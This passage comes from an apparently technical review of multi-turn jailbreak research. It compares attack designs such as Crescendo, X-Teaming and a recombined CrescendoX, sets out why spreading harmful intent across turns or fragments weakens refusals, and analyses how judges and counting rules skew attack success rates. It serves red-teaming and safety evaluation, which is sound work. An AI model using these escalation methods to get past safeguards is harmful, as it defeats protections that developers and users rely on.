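- flow control $C$ decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop.

In the notation used earlier for messages, replies and history, with $x$ for the harmful behaviour that the tester wants, one turn runs as follows:

$$q_t \sim G(\pi, x, H_{t-1}, e_{<t}), \qquad r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1}), \qquad e_t = E(r_t, x), \qquad a_t = C(H_t, e_t)$$

The generator can use the history and all earlier scores, $e_{<t}$, when it writes $q_t$. The target replies, the judge scores the reply, and flow control picks the action $a_t$. If that action is a retry, refinement replaces $q_t$ with $U(q_t, e_t)$ and the turn runs again. The attack can thus use the judge's scores to choose messages as well as to count successes. A generator that writes the whole sequence before the conversation starts uses only $\pi$ and $x$, not the history.

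Zhang and colleagues sort five well-known attacks by these modules:

| Attack | Judge | Strategy | When messages are written | Refinement | Flow control follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Five-point | Fixed | During the conversation | From the target's reply | Refusals |
| Chain of Attack | Yes or no | Fixed | Beforehand | From the target's reply | Similarity to the goal |
| Foot-in-the-Door | Yes or no | Fixed | Beforehand | Adds an intermediate step | Refusals |
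| ActorBreaker | Five-point | New for each request | Beforehand | From the target's reply | Refusals |
| X-Teaming | Five-point | New for each request | During the conversation | From written feedback | The judge's score |

In this scheme, Crescendo and X-Teaming are adaptive writers and the other three are adjustable plans, but the boundary isn't firm. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) groups Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door with the methods that write during the conversation, presumably because both revise their plans as they go.

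Attacks with the same name can choose their messages in different ways, so two papers' Crescendo scores may come from quite different tests. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) ran Crescendo as five turns from a prepared bank of messages, with at most two substitutions per conversation. In *MT-JailBench*, an attacker model writes every Crescendo message from scratch.

### Which parts matter

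Zhang and colleagues tested how much each module contributes by starting from Crescendo, with GPT-4o as the target, and swapping in the other attacks' generators one at a time. They kept the best generator and did the same with refinement, then with flow control. Each version had five turns, up to three retries per turn and at most 20 exchanges with the target.

Prompt generation accounted for most of the variation in success rate. Crescendo's generator did best, and replacing it lowered the success rate substantially. Changes to refinement and flow control had moderate effects. The two generators that write prompts during the conversation had higher success rates than the others, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may make better use of the target's replies. Sheoran and Hao's medical test, which used a different target and attacker, is consistent with these results.

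Flow control probably had less scope in this experiment than in the complete attacks. To make the modules fit together, the researchers limited each generator to one plan and removed Chain of Attack's ability to go back to an earlier turn. ActorBreaker normally restarts with a new plan after a failure, which is impossible when the generator has only one. The experiment also followed only one path through the possible combinations, on one target. The ranking of the modules is therefore less certain than the finding that generation matters a great deal.

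Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker needs many strategies. X-Teaming uses a different strategy from a prepared pool in each run. Crescendo has only one, but its attacker model writes with some randomness, so repeated runs produce different conversations. They gave both generators the same refinement and flow control and ran each up to 15 times per request, stopping once an attack succeeded. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while X-Teaming reached a similar rate more slowly.

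The pool may have added so little because conversations that began differently drifted towards the same wording. Against Llama 3 70B, X-Teaming's opening messages varied more from run to run than Crescendo's, with an average similarity of 0.756 compared with 0.784, but both methods scored 0.784 when averaged over all turns. The conversations may have converged because they were all heading for the same harmful request.

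A long list of named strategies is therefore weak evidence that a test is thorough. In the Cisco tests, Conley and Chang also found that strategy labels separated models more than they changed the average difficulty.

### Recombined attacks and low scores

Zhang and colleagues then joined Crescendo's generator to X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. They ran this combination, CrescendoX, and its two source attacks on 21 targets with the same judge, a fixed budget and no restarts. CrescendoX had the highest success rate on 19 of them. Its median lead over the better source attack, across all 21, was about 14 points. Six of the targets show how much the lead varied:

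| Target | Crescendo | X-Teaming | CrescendoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 28.3% | 23.3% | 65.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 36.5% | 39.6% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5 | 25.2% | 32.7% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9% | 40.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% | 3.1% | 24.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 18.2% |

The test covered 159 harmful behaviours, and CrescendoX succeeded on one more of them than plain Crescendo did against Gemini 3 Pro. Against the two Claude models, plain Crescendo succeeded on ten more behaviours in one case and five more in the other, differences small enough to be chance.

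X-Teaming succeeded on one of the 159 behaviours with Claude Haiku 4.5, while Crescendo succeeded on 34 with the same attacker model writing the messages. A buyer who saw only X-Teaming's result could reasonably conclude that the model was almost immune. A success proves that the target can fail on a request, but a failure shows only that that particular attack didn't work within its budget, so an attack success rate is better read as a minimum than as an estimate of the target's total vulnerability.

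The choice of writer can also reverse how models rank on safety. Qwen 3.5 Flash looked safer than Qwen 3.5 Plus under both source attacks but was 13 points worse under CrescendoX. Testing with several writers would guard against this better than testing with one, since even CrescendoX was not the strongest attack in every case.

Even the highest figures in the table could be too low. The attacker in every case was Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, and Panfilov and colleagues' results suggest that a more capable attacker would find more failures, particularly in targets that are more capable than Qwen. Any low scores for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and the Claude models may also be partly due to filters that stopped some of the attacks, since these models run on their developers' own systems.

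## How earlier turns change the target's answer

The target model's parameters are the same at turn five as at turn one, so any explanation of the multi-turn effect has to identify something about the earlier conversation that makes a refusal less likely. Researchers have proposed four candidates:

- the tester spreads the harmful intent over messages that each look harmless;
- the target tends to continue the pattern of its earlier replies;
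- safety training consists mostly of short exchanges in English, so long conversations are unfamiliar;
- the rules that the target learned in training have less influence in a long text.

*SafeMT* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, proposes versions of all but the third as hypotheses. All four could be true at once, but some have stronger evidence than others.

### Intent spread over several messages

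A model has to recognise a request as harmful before it can refuse it on those grounds. In the restaurant example, no single message asked for the recipe. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested how much this matters by giving 15 models the same 100 harmful requests in two forms. In one, the whole request appeared in the text. In the other, the researchers broke it into two to four fragments, none of which stated the full aim. Both forms ended with the same neutral instruction, and some versions also contained thousands of tokens of unrelated text from books. The average share of safe replies was:

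| Form of the request | No extra text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| In fragments | 55% | 43% | 42% |

Splitting the request into fragments reduced safety by 45 points, even with no extra text. Confusion can't explain the unsafe replies, because a model has to piece an aim together before it can fulfil it. In a control with harmless aims, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20b correctly combined every four-fragment example at 64,000 tokens, but only 40 percent of its replies to the harmful versions were safe.

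At 64,000 tokens, raising the larger GPT-oss-120b's reasoning setting from low to high increased its rate of safe replies from 12 to 63 percent. Recognising an aim scattered across fragments seems to take computation that the low setting doesn't allow. Fu and colleagues sent all the fragments in one prompt, so their experiment shows that scattered intent can defeat refusal, but not how much of the rise in attack success over multiple turns it causes.

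Early messages in a gradual conversation may also succeed because they ask for something milder. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, rewrote 265 requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic. Models had sometimes refused the original requests, but they answered 263 of the rewritten ones on all four tries. None of these requests came from the study's most harmful category.

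Splitting a task doesn't help the tester if the aim stays visible. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) put real cybersecurity questions from a public forum to eight models, first directly and then after a dialogue that worked through the task in stages and included the original request. Full compliance fell from 74.2 to 57.2 percent overall, and it fell in six of the eight models. Of the 105 replies that changed from compliance to refusal, 57 referred to the earlier dialogue, compared with 14 of the 298 that remained compliant. The earlier turns seem to have given the models more reason to refuse here.

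### The representation-engineering study

Intent spread over several messages should show up in the model's internal state. As the model processes text, each layer converts every token into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Tokens that play similar roles tend to have similar representations, so researchers can train a classifier to distinguish, for example, harmful replies from harmless ones using only these numbers.

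Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Crescendo, the gradually escalating attack, in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They studied Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of it with circuit breakers. This defence retrains a model so that harmful text produces internal representations unlike the original ones, which disrupts the harmful output.

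The researchers chose ten harmful objectives that both the original model and its circuit-breaker version refuse when asked directly, and ran 20 automated attacks per objective on each model. Each attack could last up to ten turns and backtrack up to ten times. The attacks succeeded 64.2 percent of the time against the original model and 54.2 percent against the circuit-breaker version, where success rates ranged from 7 to 94 percent depending on the objective. With 20 runs per objective, each objective's rate should be a multiple of 5 percent, but most aren't, so some runs seem to be missing from the totals.

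The developers of circuit breakers had reported an average success rate of 3.8 percent for single-turn attacks that the defence had not seen in training. The Crescendo runs differed from those tests in their objectives, judge and budget as well as the number of turns, and their automated judge didn't always agree with the researchers about what counted as a success. Still, a gap of 50 points is hard to attribute to judging alone, and it suggests that a defence built on single exchanges transfers poorly to conversations.

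To find out why, Bullwinkel and colleagues carried out five successful attacks by hand and examined the last, harmful reply in each. They kept that reply fixed and varied how much of the conversation came before it. With $n$ turns in total and only the last $k$ of them as input, the representation is

$$R(k) = M^{(\ell)}\big(q_{n-k+1}, r_{n-k+1}, \dots, q_n, r_n\big)\big[T_{r_n}\big]$$

where $M^{(\ell)}$ is the output of the model's layer $\ell$, and $T_{r_n}$ picks out the tokens of the final reply. With $k = 1$, the model sees only the last message and reply. With $k = n$, it sees the whole conversation. Since the reply is identical each time, any change in its representation must come from the text before it.

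The researchers then trained a classifier on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn exchanges. It labelled over 99 percent of held-out tokens correctly, but the researchers had split the data randomly by token, so parts of the same reply could appear in both training and test data. As $k$ increased, the classifier labelled a smaller share of the final reply's tokens harmful. The largest drop usually came with the first added turn, and with the full conversation the classifier labelled most of the tokens harmless. When the researchers replaced the history with a direct statement of the harmful objective, the share labelled harmful rose sharply.

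Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that because each message lacks an explicit harmful context, the model's representations stay in a harmless region and it keeps complying. This explanation fits the evidence on scattered intent but is based on five conversations with two closely related models. All five attacks succeeded, so the study can't show whether the shift is smaller when an attack fails. The classifier was also trained only on single-turn text, so it may partly have picked up differences unrelated to harm between single exchanges and conversations.

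Two other studies of internal signals suggest that the wording of the request matters more than the presence of a conversation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, measured a signal in Llama-3-8B that is strong when the model refuses. It was 2.35 for plain harmful requests and fell to 0.13 at the first turn of their attack, 0.08 at the second and about zero at the third. Nearly all of the drop came at the first turn, which already presented the request in softer terms. In *ALTSTEER* (2026), a detector based on a similar signal fired on 93.0 percent of openly harmful requests sent alone and 89.5 percent of those that followed one harmless exchange on a related topic.

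### The pull of earlier replies

Language models learn to continue text, so when the assistant has already answered three questions helpfully, the most natural continuation is a fourth helpful answer. On this account, the target's own earlier replies make it less likely to refuse later requests.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by hiding the earlier replies while the model processed the last one. In some of the five conversations, the share of tokens labelled harmful rose, as the account predicts. In others it hardly changed, and the tester's messages seem to have mattered more. The researchers also pasted the whole conversation into a single user message, so nothing marked the earlier replies as the model's own. The representations were almost identical to those from the original conversation, and the harmful request generally still worked. If there is a pull towards consistency, it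 seems to come from the text, regardless of who wrote it.

Yang and colleagues tested eight models on 50 cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. They sent the requests with no history and after a forged history in which the assistant had either accepted or refused the same request twice. Full compliance was 57.8 percent after the forged refusals, 75.3 percent with no history and 81.0 percent after the forged acceptances. Earlier refusals therefore lowered compliance by about three times as much as earlier acceptances raised it.

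Compliance was higher after a forged acceptance than after a refusal, even when the acceptance concerned a different task. In a smaller test with 20 requests, compliance was 42 percent after a refusal, 68 percent after an unrelated acceptance and 77 percent after a related one. Forged refusals had almost no effect on clearly harmless requests, which the models still answered in 397 of 400 cases.

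Li and colleagues kept the final message fixed and changed the earlier conversation. Compliance fell when they shortened the history or inserted a refusal. It also fell when they shuffled the turns, so the effect doesn't depend only on which words are present. But a shuffled conversation may make less sense, and that alone could change the answer.

Jordan's main experiment used real refusals, and its results are harder to reconcile with a simple pull towards consistency. Nine models received 60 questions that each asked for a negative opinion about a type of real institution. Sometimes the question came first. In other conversations it followed a harmless factual question, or a more extreme version of the same request that the model had usually refused. Four of the models show how far the results diverged:

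| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

One harmless, cooperative exchange lowered compliance in all nine models. A prior refusal more than doubled compliance in Opus 5 and nearly eliminated it in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jordan suggests that a model stays consistent with what its refusal covered. For example, a model that declined to rank every institution and insult anyone who disagreed can still name one institution without contradicting itself. This explanation is based only on the models' behaviour, and the questions asked for opinions, not dangerous material. On refused requests from public benchmarks, the prior-refusal technique did not significantly increase compliance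 in any model, and compliance in Opus 5 fell by 13 points.

Earlier replies can change later ones, but whether they make failures more or less likely depends on the model and on what the replies contain. A multi-turn test that opens with small talk won't necessarily find more failures than one that starts with the topic being tested.

### Training on short English exchanges

The hypothesis of Singhania and colleagues about short, English training conversations is hard to check, because developers rarely publish enough about their training data.

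Some indirect evidence supports the part about length. Circuit breakers were trained on single exchanges and did badly against Crescendo. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) trained models that handle images and text on dialogues of one to ten turns, and multi-turn safety improved substantially while single-turn performance held up. This shows that longer training dialogues can help, but not that a lack of them caused the failures in other models. A stronger test would train two copies of one model on the same harmful requests, giving one copy the requests as single prompts and the other the requests within conversations.

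The claim about English has weaker support. An appendix to Singhania and colleagues' paper gives the failure rate after an initial refusal for each language: 3.8 percent in English, 6.8 in Spanish, 7.7 in German and 9.2 in French. Refusals therefore held best in English. But the rate in Japanese was only 5.7 percent, although Japanese had by far the highest failure rate overall. If refusals simply became less stable with distance from English, the rate in Japanese should have been higher than in French.

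### Long contexts

Safety rules might also lose influence as the text grows. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, 64,000 tokens of surrounding text lowered the share of safe replies to whole requests by an average of only five percentage points, but Gemini 3 Flash's share fell from 100 to 55 percent.

The conversations in most multi-turn tests are far shorter than that. Singhania and colleagues limited each reply to 1,000 tokens, so the fifth message came after at most 4,000 tokens of replies, plus the tester's short messages. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 15-point rise in English, especially since much of the rise came at the second turn.

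The decline also starts early in much longer conversations. Salmani and Lewis ran one set of conversations to 51 replies and a separate set to six. By the sixth reply, the share of safe replies had fallen to between 38 and 61 percent, roughly 70 percent of the total decline. Salmani and Lewis think earlier concessions may have influenced later replies, but they note that length, repetition and accumulated replies all increased together, so their experiment can't separate their effects.

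Very long contexts can raise or lower a model's refusal rate. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful tasks for AI agents (models that can use tools). GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to about 40 percent, while GPT-5's stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80 percent and fell to about 10 percent according to the abstract, but only by half according to the results section. At 200,000 tokens, Grok could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so refusing less didn't make it more useful to an attacker.

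In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), Claude Haiku's refusal rate on questions with a false premise rose from zero to 89.6 percent as the context grew from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. The questions were misleading rather than harmful, but the result is another reason to doubt that models simply lose the ability to refuse.

The clearest evidence that the refusal signal weakens with length comes from long reasoning rather than long conversations. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that the internal refusal signal in Qwen3-14B became weaker as the model's reasoning text grew from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, while the signal for harmless requests barely changed. If a model reasons at length before each reply, its refusal signal might therefore weaken even in a short conversation, but Fu and colleagues found that more reasoning improved safety. The content of the reasoning probably matters more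 than its length.

### Conversations that open with a refusal

Earlier turns can also protect the target. In Singhania and colleagues' experiment, across all languages and targets, 29 percent of conversations opened with a refusal, and only 6.64 percent of those later produced an unsafe reply. The overall failure rate was 54.7 percent, so the rate $x$ for the remaining conversations follows from

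$$0.29 \times 6.64 + 0.71\,x = 54.7, \qquad x \approx 74$$

The contrast between 7 and 74 percent is somewhat unfair because the second group includes the conversations that failed on the first reply, which were 30.5 percent of the total. About 40 percent of all conversations opened with a reply that was safe but not a refusal, and around 22 percent opened that way and failed later. The failure rate for conversations with such an opening was therefore about 55 percent, which is a better comparison for the first group's 6.64 percent.

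Singhania and colleagues attribute the difference to the refusal staying in the context until the conversation ends. But starters that draw refusals are often openly harmful, and their topics may be harder to exploit regardless of the conversation history. The Multi-Jail prompts, for instance, drew the most refusals and had the lowest success rate.

Attacks succeeded less often after an initial refusal, and differences between targets don't explain this gap. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters refused most often, but even within that model, attacks succeeded in 8 percent of conversations with an initial refusal and about 66 percent of the others. The attacker model, Mixtral, may have contributed to the gap. It read each refusal before writing its next message and could not go back to retry, so its follow-ups may have been weaker after a refusal.

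An experiment could separate these explanations by using the same starters in two conditions. After each starter, the researchers would randomly insert either a refusal or a harmless answer, then send the same four follow-up messages. If having a refusal in the context protects the target, the target should fail less often in conversations that contain one. If harder starters explain the gap, it should fail at about the same rate in both conditions. Repeating the test with an attacker model that adapts its messages would show how much a refusal affects the attacker. A cheaper version would run each starter many times and compare the conversations where the target happened to refuse with those where it didn't.

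Yang and colleagues' forged histories come closest to this design. Their inserted refusals lowered compliance by 17.5 points compared with a direct request, and by about 23 points compared with an inserted acceptance. The gap in Singhania and colleagues' data is about 48 points. We can't just subtract one gap from the other, because the requests and models differed and Yang and colleagues didn't follow up with further pressure. Still, the figures suggest that a refusal in the context itself lowers compliance, and that harder starters probably account for a good part of the rest of the 48-point gap.

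A cautious first reply that isn't a refusal offers much less protection than a refusal does. In Jamil and Schmitt's medical test, 2,915 conversations began with a fully safe reply, and 61.4 percent of them later became unsafe. In the Amazon experiment, the rate was similar, at 55 percent, after safe first replies that weren't refusals.

Even a firm refusal may not last if the user gives a reason. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 398 requests that looked harmful but had a harmless purpose. The simulated user explained that purpose in some conversations, and in others only objected, rephrased the request or made small talk. Zheng and colleagues found that conversations reached similar levels of harm however cautiously the model had begun. On a five-point scale, the worst reply in a conversation was on average 0.6 to 2.4 points more harmful than the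 first when the user explained, and 0.2 to 1.8 points when the user didn't. In the Amazon experiment, Mixtral was told only to stay on topic, so its low success rate after a refusal may be a poor guide to how often a tester who offers a plausible explanation would succeed.

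## How replies are judged and successes counted

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the judge that decides which replies are unsafe and on the rule that turns those verdicts into a percentage. Neither choice involves the target model, and changing either one can shift the ASR by more than the 15 points that four extra turns added in the Amazon experiment.

### Two judges on the same conversations

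Singhania and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as their judge. It classified attacks on the four larger targets as successful in about 47 percent of conversations by turn five, averaged over seven languages. With Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, as the judge, the average fell to 11 percent. The researchers describe Llama Guard's rates as four to five times lower overall.

To find out which judge was more accurate, they read some of the conversations themselves. They concluded that Llama Guard missed many unsafe replies that Claude caught, but that the replies Llama Guard did flag were unsafe. They don't say how many conversations they read, so the review supports their choice of Claude but doesn't show how often Claude was wrong. They recommend more systematic human checks for production systems. Both judges worked from the same instructions, which may have put Llama Guard at a disadvantage,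 because Meta trained it to apply a particular list of hazards.

The gap between the judges varied, so a reader can't correct for it with a constant factor. Claude's rates ran from 36 percent in the safest language to 62 percent in the least safe, a ratio of 1.7. Llama Guard's ran from 5.8 to 21.5 percent, a ratio of 3.7. Llama Guard made the models look safer and the relative differences between languages look larger.

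The same classifier made the opposite mistake in another study. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compares Llama Guard 3 with human raters on 97 replies. They agreed on 94.8 percent, and all five errors were safe replies that Llama Guard had counted as successful attacks. ShieldGemma-9B, a classifier from Google, was too lenient and missed ten replies that the raters considered successes. A judge's reputation for being strict or lenient therefore poorly predicts how it will behave on new replies.

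*Automating Deception* (2025), a study of multi-turn attacks, reports 98.0 percent agreement between human reviewers and its judge, Gemini 1.5 Flash. But agreement this high is easier to reach when most replies either clearly refuse or clearly comply.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) focuses on difficult cases. It ran five single-turn attacks on four open models and kept only the replies that one automated judge had marked as harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these replies and found 1,437 harmful, or 22 percent. (The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did only slightly better than chance.

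That result applies only to disputed replies. Most failed attacks end in an obvious refusal, which a judge rarely gets wrong, and the selection removed nearly all of these refusals. Multi-turn attacks may produce more disputed replies than blunt single prompts, since they approach the forbidden material gradually, but the study didn't test multi-turn attacks.

Judge errors can also create a difference between two equally safe models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express the expected result of a test with one reply per request as

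$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of unsafe replies that the judge catches, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. In their example, two systems both fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80 percent of each system's replies. Yet the measured rates are 46 and 60 percent.

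The formula shows how this can happen. For the system at 46 percent, the judge catches 76 percent of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 16 percent of safe ones. For the system at 60 percent, the rates are 90 and 30 percent. The judge's overall accuracy is the same for both systems, but it flags the second system's replies more readily because of their style. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which two judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe reply as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models. They recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each target and each attack.

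### Attacks that bring their own judge

Published attacks often come with a judge, and their developers report success by its verdicts. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang and colleagues compared those figures with a stricter rule, under which three judges had to agree that an attack had succeeded. Two of the judges give yes-or-no verdicts and come from Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door. The other uses a five-point scale adapted from ActorBreaker and X-Teaming. These are the results with GPT-4o as the target:

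| Attack | Its own judge | All three judges | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 49.1% | −43.4 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 72.6% | −15.3 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | −69.2 |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 64.8% | −9.4 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 43.4% | −21.4 |

Foot-in-the-Door's success rate was 13 points higher than Crescendo's under the original judges but 47 points lower under the joint rule. The pattern was similar on GPT-5, where Foot-in-the-Door's rate fell from 71.1 to 12.0 percent.

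The yes-or-no judges were generally more permissive than the five-point one, but that doesn't fully explain the differences between judges. They gave similar success rates for most attacks, yet on Foot-in-the-Door the judge from Chain of Attack reported less than half the rate that Foot-in-the-Door's own judge did. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge designed alongside an attack can become fitted to it, so that it may count replies as successes that other judges would reject.

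The 17.6 percent may itself be too low, because under a unanimity rule one overly strict judge can reject a real success. An attack may also stop as soon as its own judge reports success, so a lenient judge can end a conversation before the target has given a reply that the other two would count. With a stricter judge from the start, Foot-in-the-Door might have continued those conversations and succeeded more often than the rejudged replies suggest.

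Agreement among judges doesn't prove that they are right, either. On some of the requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were almost unanimous but disagreed with the human labels. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies of model evaluation and safety in *EvalSafetyGap* and concluded that agreement among model judges isn't enough to validate them. They want judges compared with people or with some criterion in the task itself.

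Some comparisons hold when the judge changes. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models to assess the user's intent and commit to a decision before replying. Judges disagreed about a substantial fraction of individual replies, but the defence outperformed rival methods under all six judges tested. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average share of safe results on five attack benchmarks rose from 59.9 percent to more than 90 percent under the main judge. A difference of that size is easier to trust than a gap of a few points, or than either rate on its own.

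### How wrong flags add up over turns

A longer conversation gives the judge more opportunities to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe replies, and its errors at different turns are independent. The chance that it flags at least one reply in a completely safe conversation of $t$ turns is

$$1 - (1-f)^t$$

If a judge wrongly flags 2 percent of safe replies and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one reply in a safe five-turn conversation is $1 - 0.98^5$, or 9.6 percent. A target that never gave an unsafe reply would therefore have a cumulative ASR of 2 percent at turn one and 9.6 percent at turn five. This relative increase of 380 percent would come entirely from judge error. At an error rate of 5 percent, the judge would flag about 23 percent of safe five-turn conversations.

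Among the plausible cases, independent errors by the judge produce the most false successes. If the judge tends to wrongly flag replies on certain topics, its errors will cluster in a few conversations, and repeated errors in one conversation count only once. If it flagged every reply in 2 percent of safe conversations and none in the others, the share of safe conversations wrongly counted as successes would stay at 2 percent however long the conversations lasted.

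The same arithmetic applies to Singhania and colleagues' English result, which rose from 21 to 36 percent. If Claude had wrongly flagged 2 percent of safe replies, independently at each turn, about 5 of the 15 added points would have been false. The false share would have been largest at turn five, the last. Of every 100 conversations, roughly 65 had not failed before that turn and about 2 of them failed there, while a 2 percent error rate alone would have produced 1.3 failures. Claude's actual error rate on these conversations is unknown, so the result can't be corrected this way. But because an error rate this small could explain most of the slow growth at the end of the curve, that growth is weak evidence that targets keep failing as conversations get longer.

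Judges also miss unsafe replies, which lowers the cumulative rate, but extra turns partly make up for this. If a judge catches only half of all unsafe replies and its errors are independent, it will catch at least one in 75 percent of the conversations that contain two. Extra turns also give the judge more chances to mistake a safe reply for an unsafe one.

Mistaken flags are a greater problem when an attack tries thousands of variants of one prompt. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one such method made up to 10,000 attempts per request, and the usual rule counts a success if the judge flags any of them. The researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, this moved the method from the highest success rate to the lowest. They recommend requiring several flagged replies per request,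 so that one mistaken flag can't count as a success.

### Ten conversations, several success rates

Even a perfect judge leaves open how to add up its verdicts. Besides the cumulative ASR, testers commonly use two other rules. In the notation used earlier, where $u_{i,s}$ is 1 for an unsafe reply and 0 for a safe one, the rates for $N$ conversations of $T$ turns are

$$ \text{final-turn} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_{i,T} \qquad \text{per-reply} = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{s=1}^{T} u_{i,s}$$

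The final-turn ASR is the share of conversations whose last reply is unsafe, and the per-reply ASR is the unsafe share of all replies.

Suppose a tester holds ten conversations of five turns each, and the judge makes no mistakes:

| Conversation | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | unsafe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| B | unsafe | safe | safe | safe | unsafe |
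| C | safe | unsafe | safe | safe | safe |
| D | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Six others | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

Two of the ten first replies are unsafe, so a single-turn test with these starters would report 20 percent. The multi-turn result depends on the rule:

| Rule | Count | Result | Compared with turn one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | A, B, C and D, out of 10 | 40% | doubles |
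| Final-turn | B and D, out of 10 | 20% | no change |
| Per-reply | 6 unsafe replies out of 50 | 12% | falls |

All three rates correctly describe the same target. The cumulative rate estimates how often a tester gets at least one unsafe reply, while the final-turn rate shows how often the target still gives an unsafe reply at the end. The per-reply rate comes closest to answering the everyday question of how much of a model's output is unsafe, and OpenAI's newer mental-health tests score replies this way. Only a separate rate for each turn shows that the failure rate fell from 20 percent at turn one to zero at turn three and then rose back to 20 percent.

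The stopping rule can change these numbers too. Many testers end a conversation at the first success. Conversations A and B would then stop after one turn, C after two and D after four. Every successful conversation would end with an unsafe reply, so the final-turn ASR would rise from 20 to 40 percent and equal the cumulative rate. The per-reply ASR would drop to 4 unsafe replies out of 38, or 10.5 percent.

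#### Success within N attempts

Other rules count requests instead of conversations. Song and colleagues report ASR@N, the share of their scripted attacks that succeed at least once within $N$ tries, for one, five and ten tries. Suppose the ten conversations above were five tries at each of two requests. If A and C belong to one request and B and D to the other, both requests have succeeded, and the rate within five tries is 100 percent. If all four belong to the same request, the rate is 50 percent.

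Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an earlier study that mixed these rules in a comparison. It reported success rates of 89 percent for its own method and 31 percent for a rival. The 89 percent came from generating 392 replies per request, picking the one that looked most harmful and having the judge score it. The 31 percent came from a single scored reply per request. If a request has a 1 percent chance of success on each independent try, 392 tries will produce at least one success 98 percent of the time. The gap therefore can't establish which method is better, even if the judge made no errors.

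#### The flipping rate

In their 2024 paper on HARM, an automated red-teaming method, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues measure how often a target's safety drops sharply in the middle of a conversation. A separately trained model gives each reply a safety score $r_i$, with higher scores for safer replies. A conversation counts as flipped if, at some point,

$$r_i - r_{i+1} \ge \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the researchers choose. The flipping rate is the share of conversations in which this happens at least once.

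If safe replies score 1 and unsafe ones score 0, with a threshold of 1, the ten conversations above have a flipping rate of 30 percent. B, C and D count because each contains a safe reply followed directly by an unsafe one. A doesn't count because its only unsafe reply came first. The flipping rate therefore leaves out failures that a single-turn test would already have found, unless the target recovers and then fails again, as in B.

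The measure is less clear-cut with graded scores. The paper describes a flip as a change from safe to unsafe, but the formula depends only on the size of the drop. A change from extremely safe to merely safe could therefore count as a flip, while a gradual decline might never count. With a threshold of 6, scores of 9, 5, 1 and −3 contain no flip, although the total drop is 12. Many multi-turn attacks use gradual escalation, so a high threshold could miss some of their successes.

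Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also published the average safety score at each turn. It fell steadily over five turns for four of their six targets. For Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, it fell at first and then rose, which a cumulative ASR would not have shown.

### Partial answers and changes of subject

The rules above classify each reply as either safe or unsafe, but many replies in long conversations are neither. Zhang and colleagues note in *MT-JailBench* that a target may refuse the final request after supplying useful information earlier in the conversation. Their three judges disagree partly because each has a different threshold for counting partial progress as success.

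The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated replies on a scale from 1 to 5. Level 2 is an indirect refusal, in which the model seems to engage but avoids giving what was requested. Level 3 is partial compliance, with some relevant information but significant caveats or gaps. Replies at level 3 or above counted as harmful. Raising the threshold to level 4 would lower every attack's success rate or leave it unchanged, and the rates would fall most for attacks that mostly obtain partial answers.

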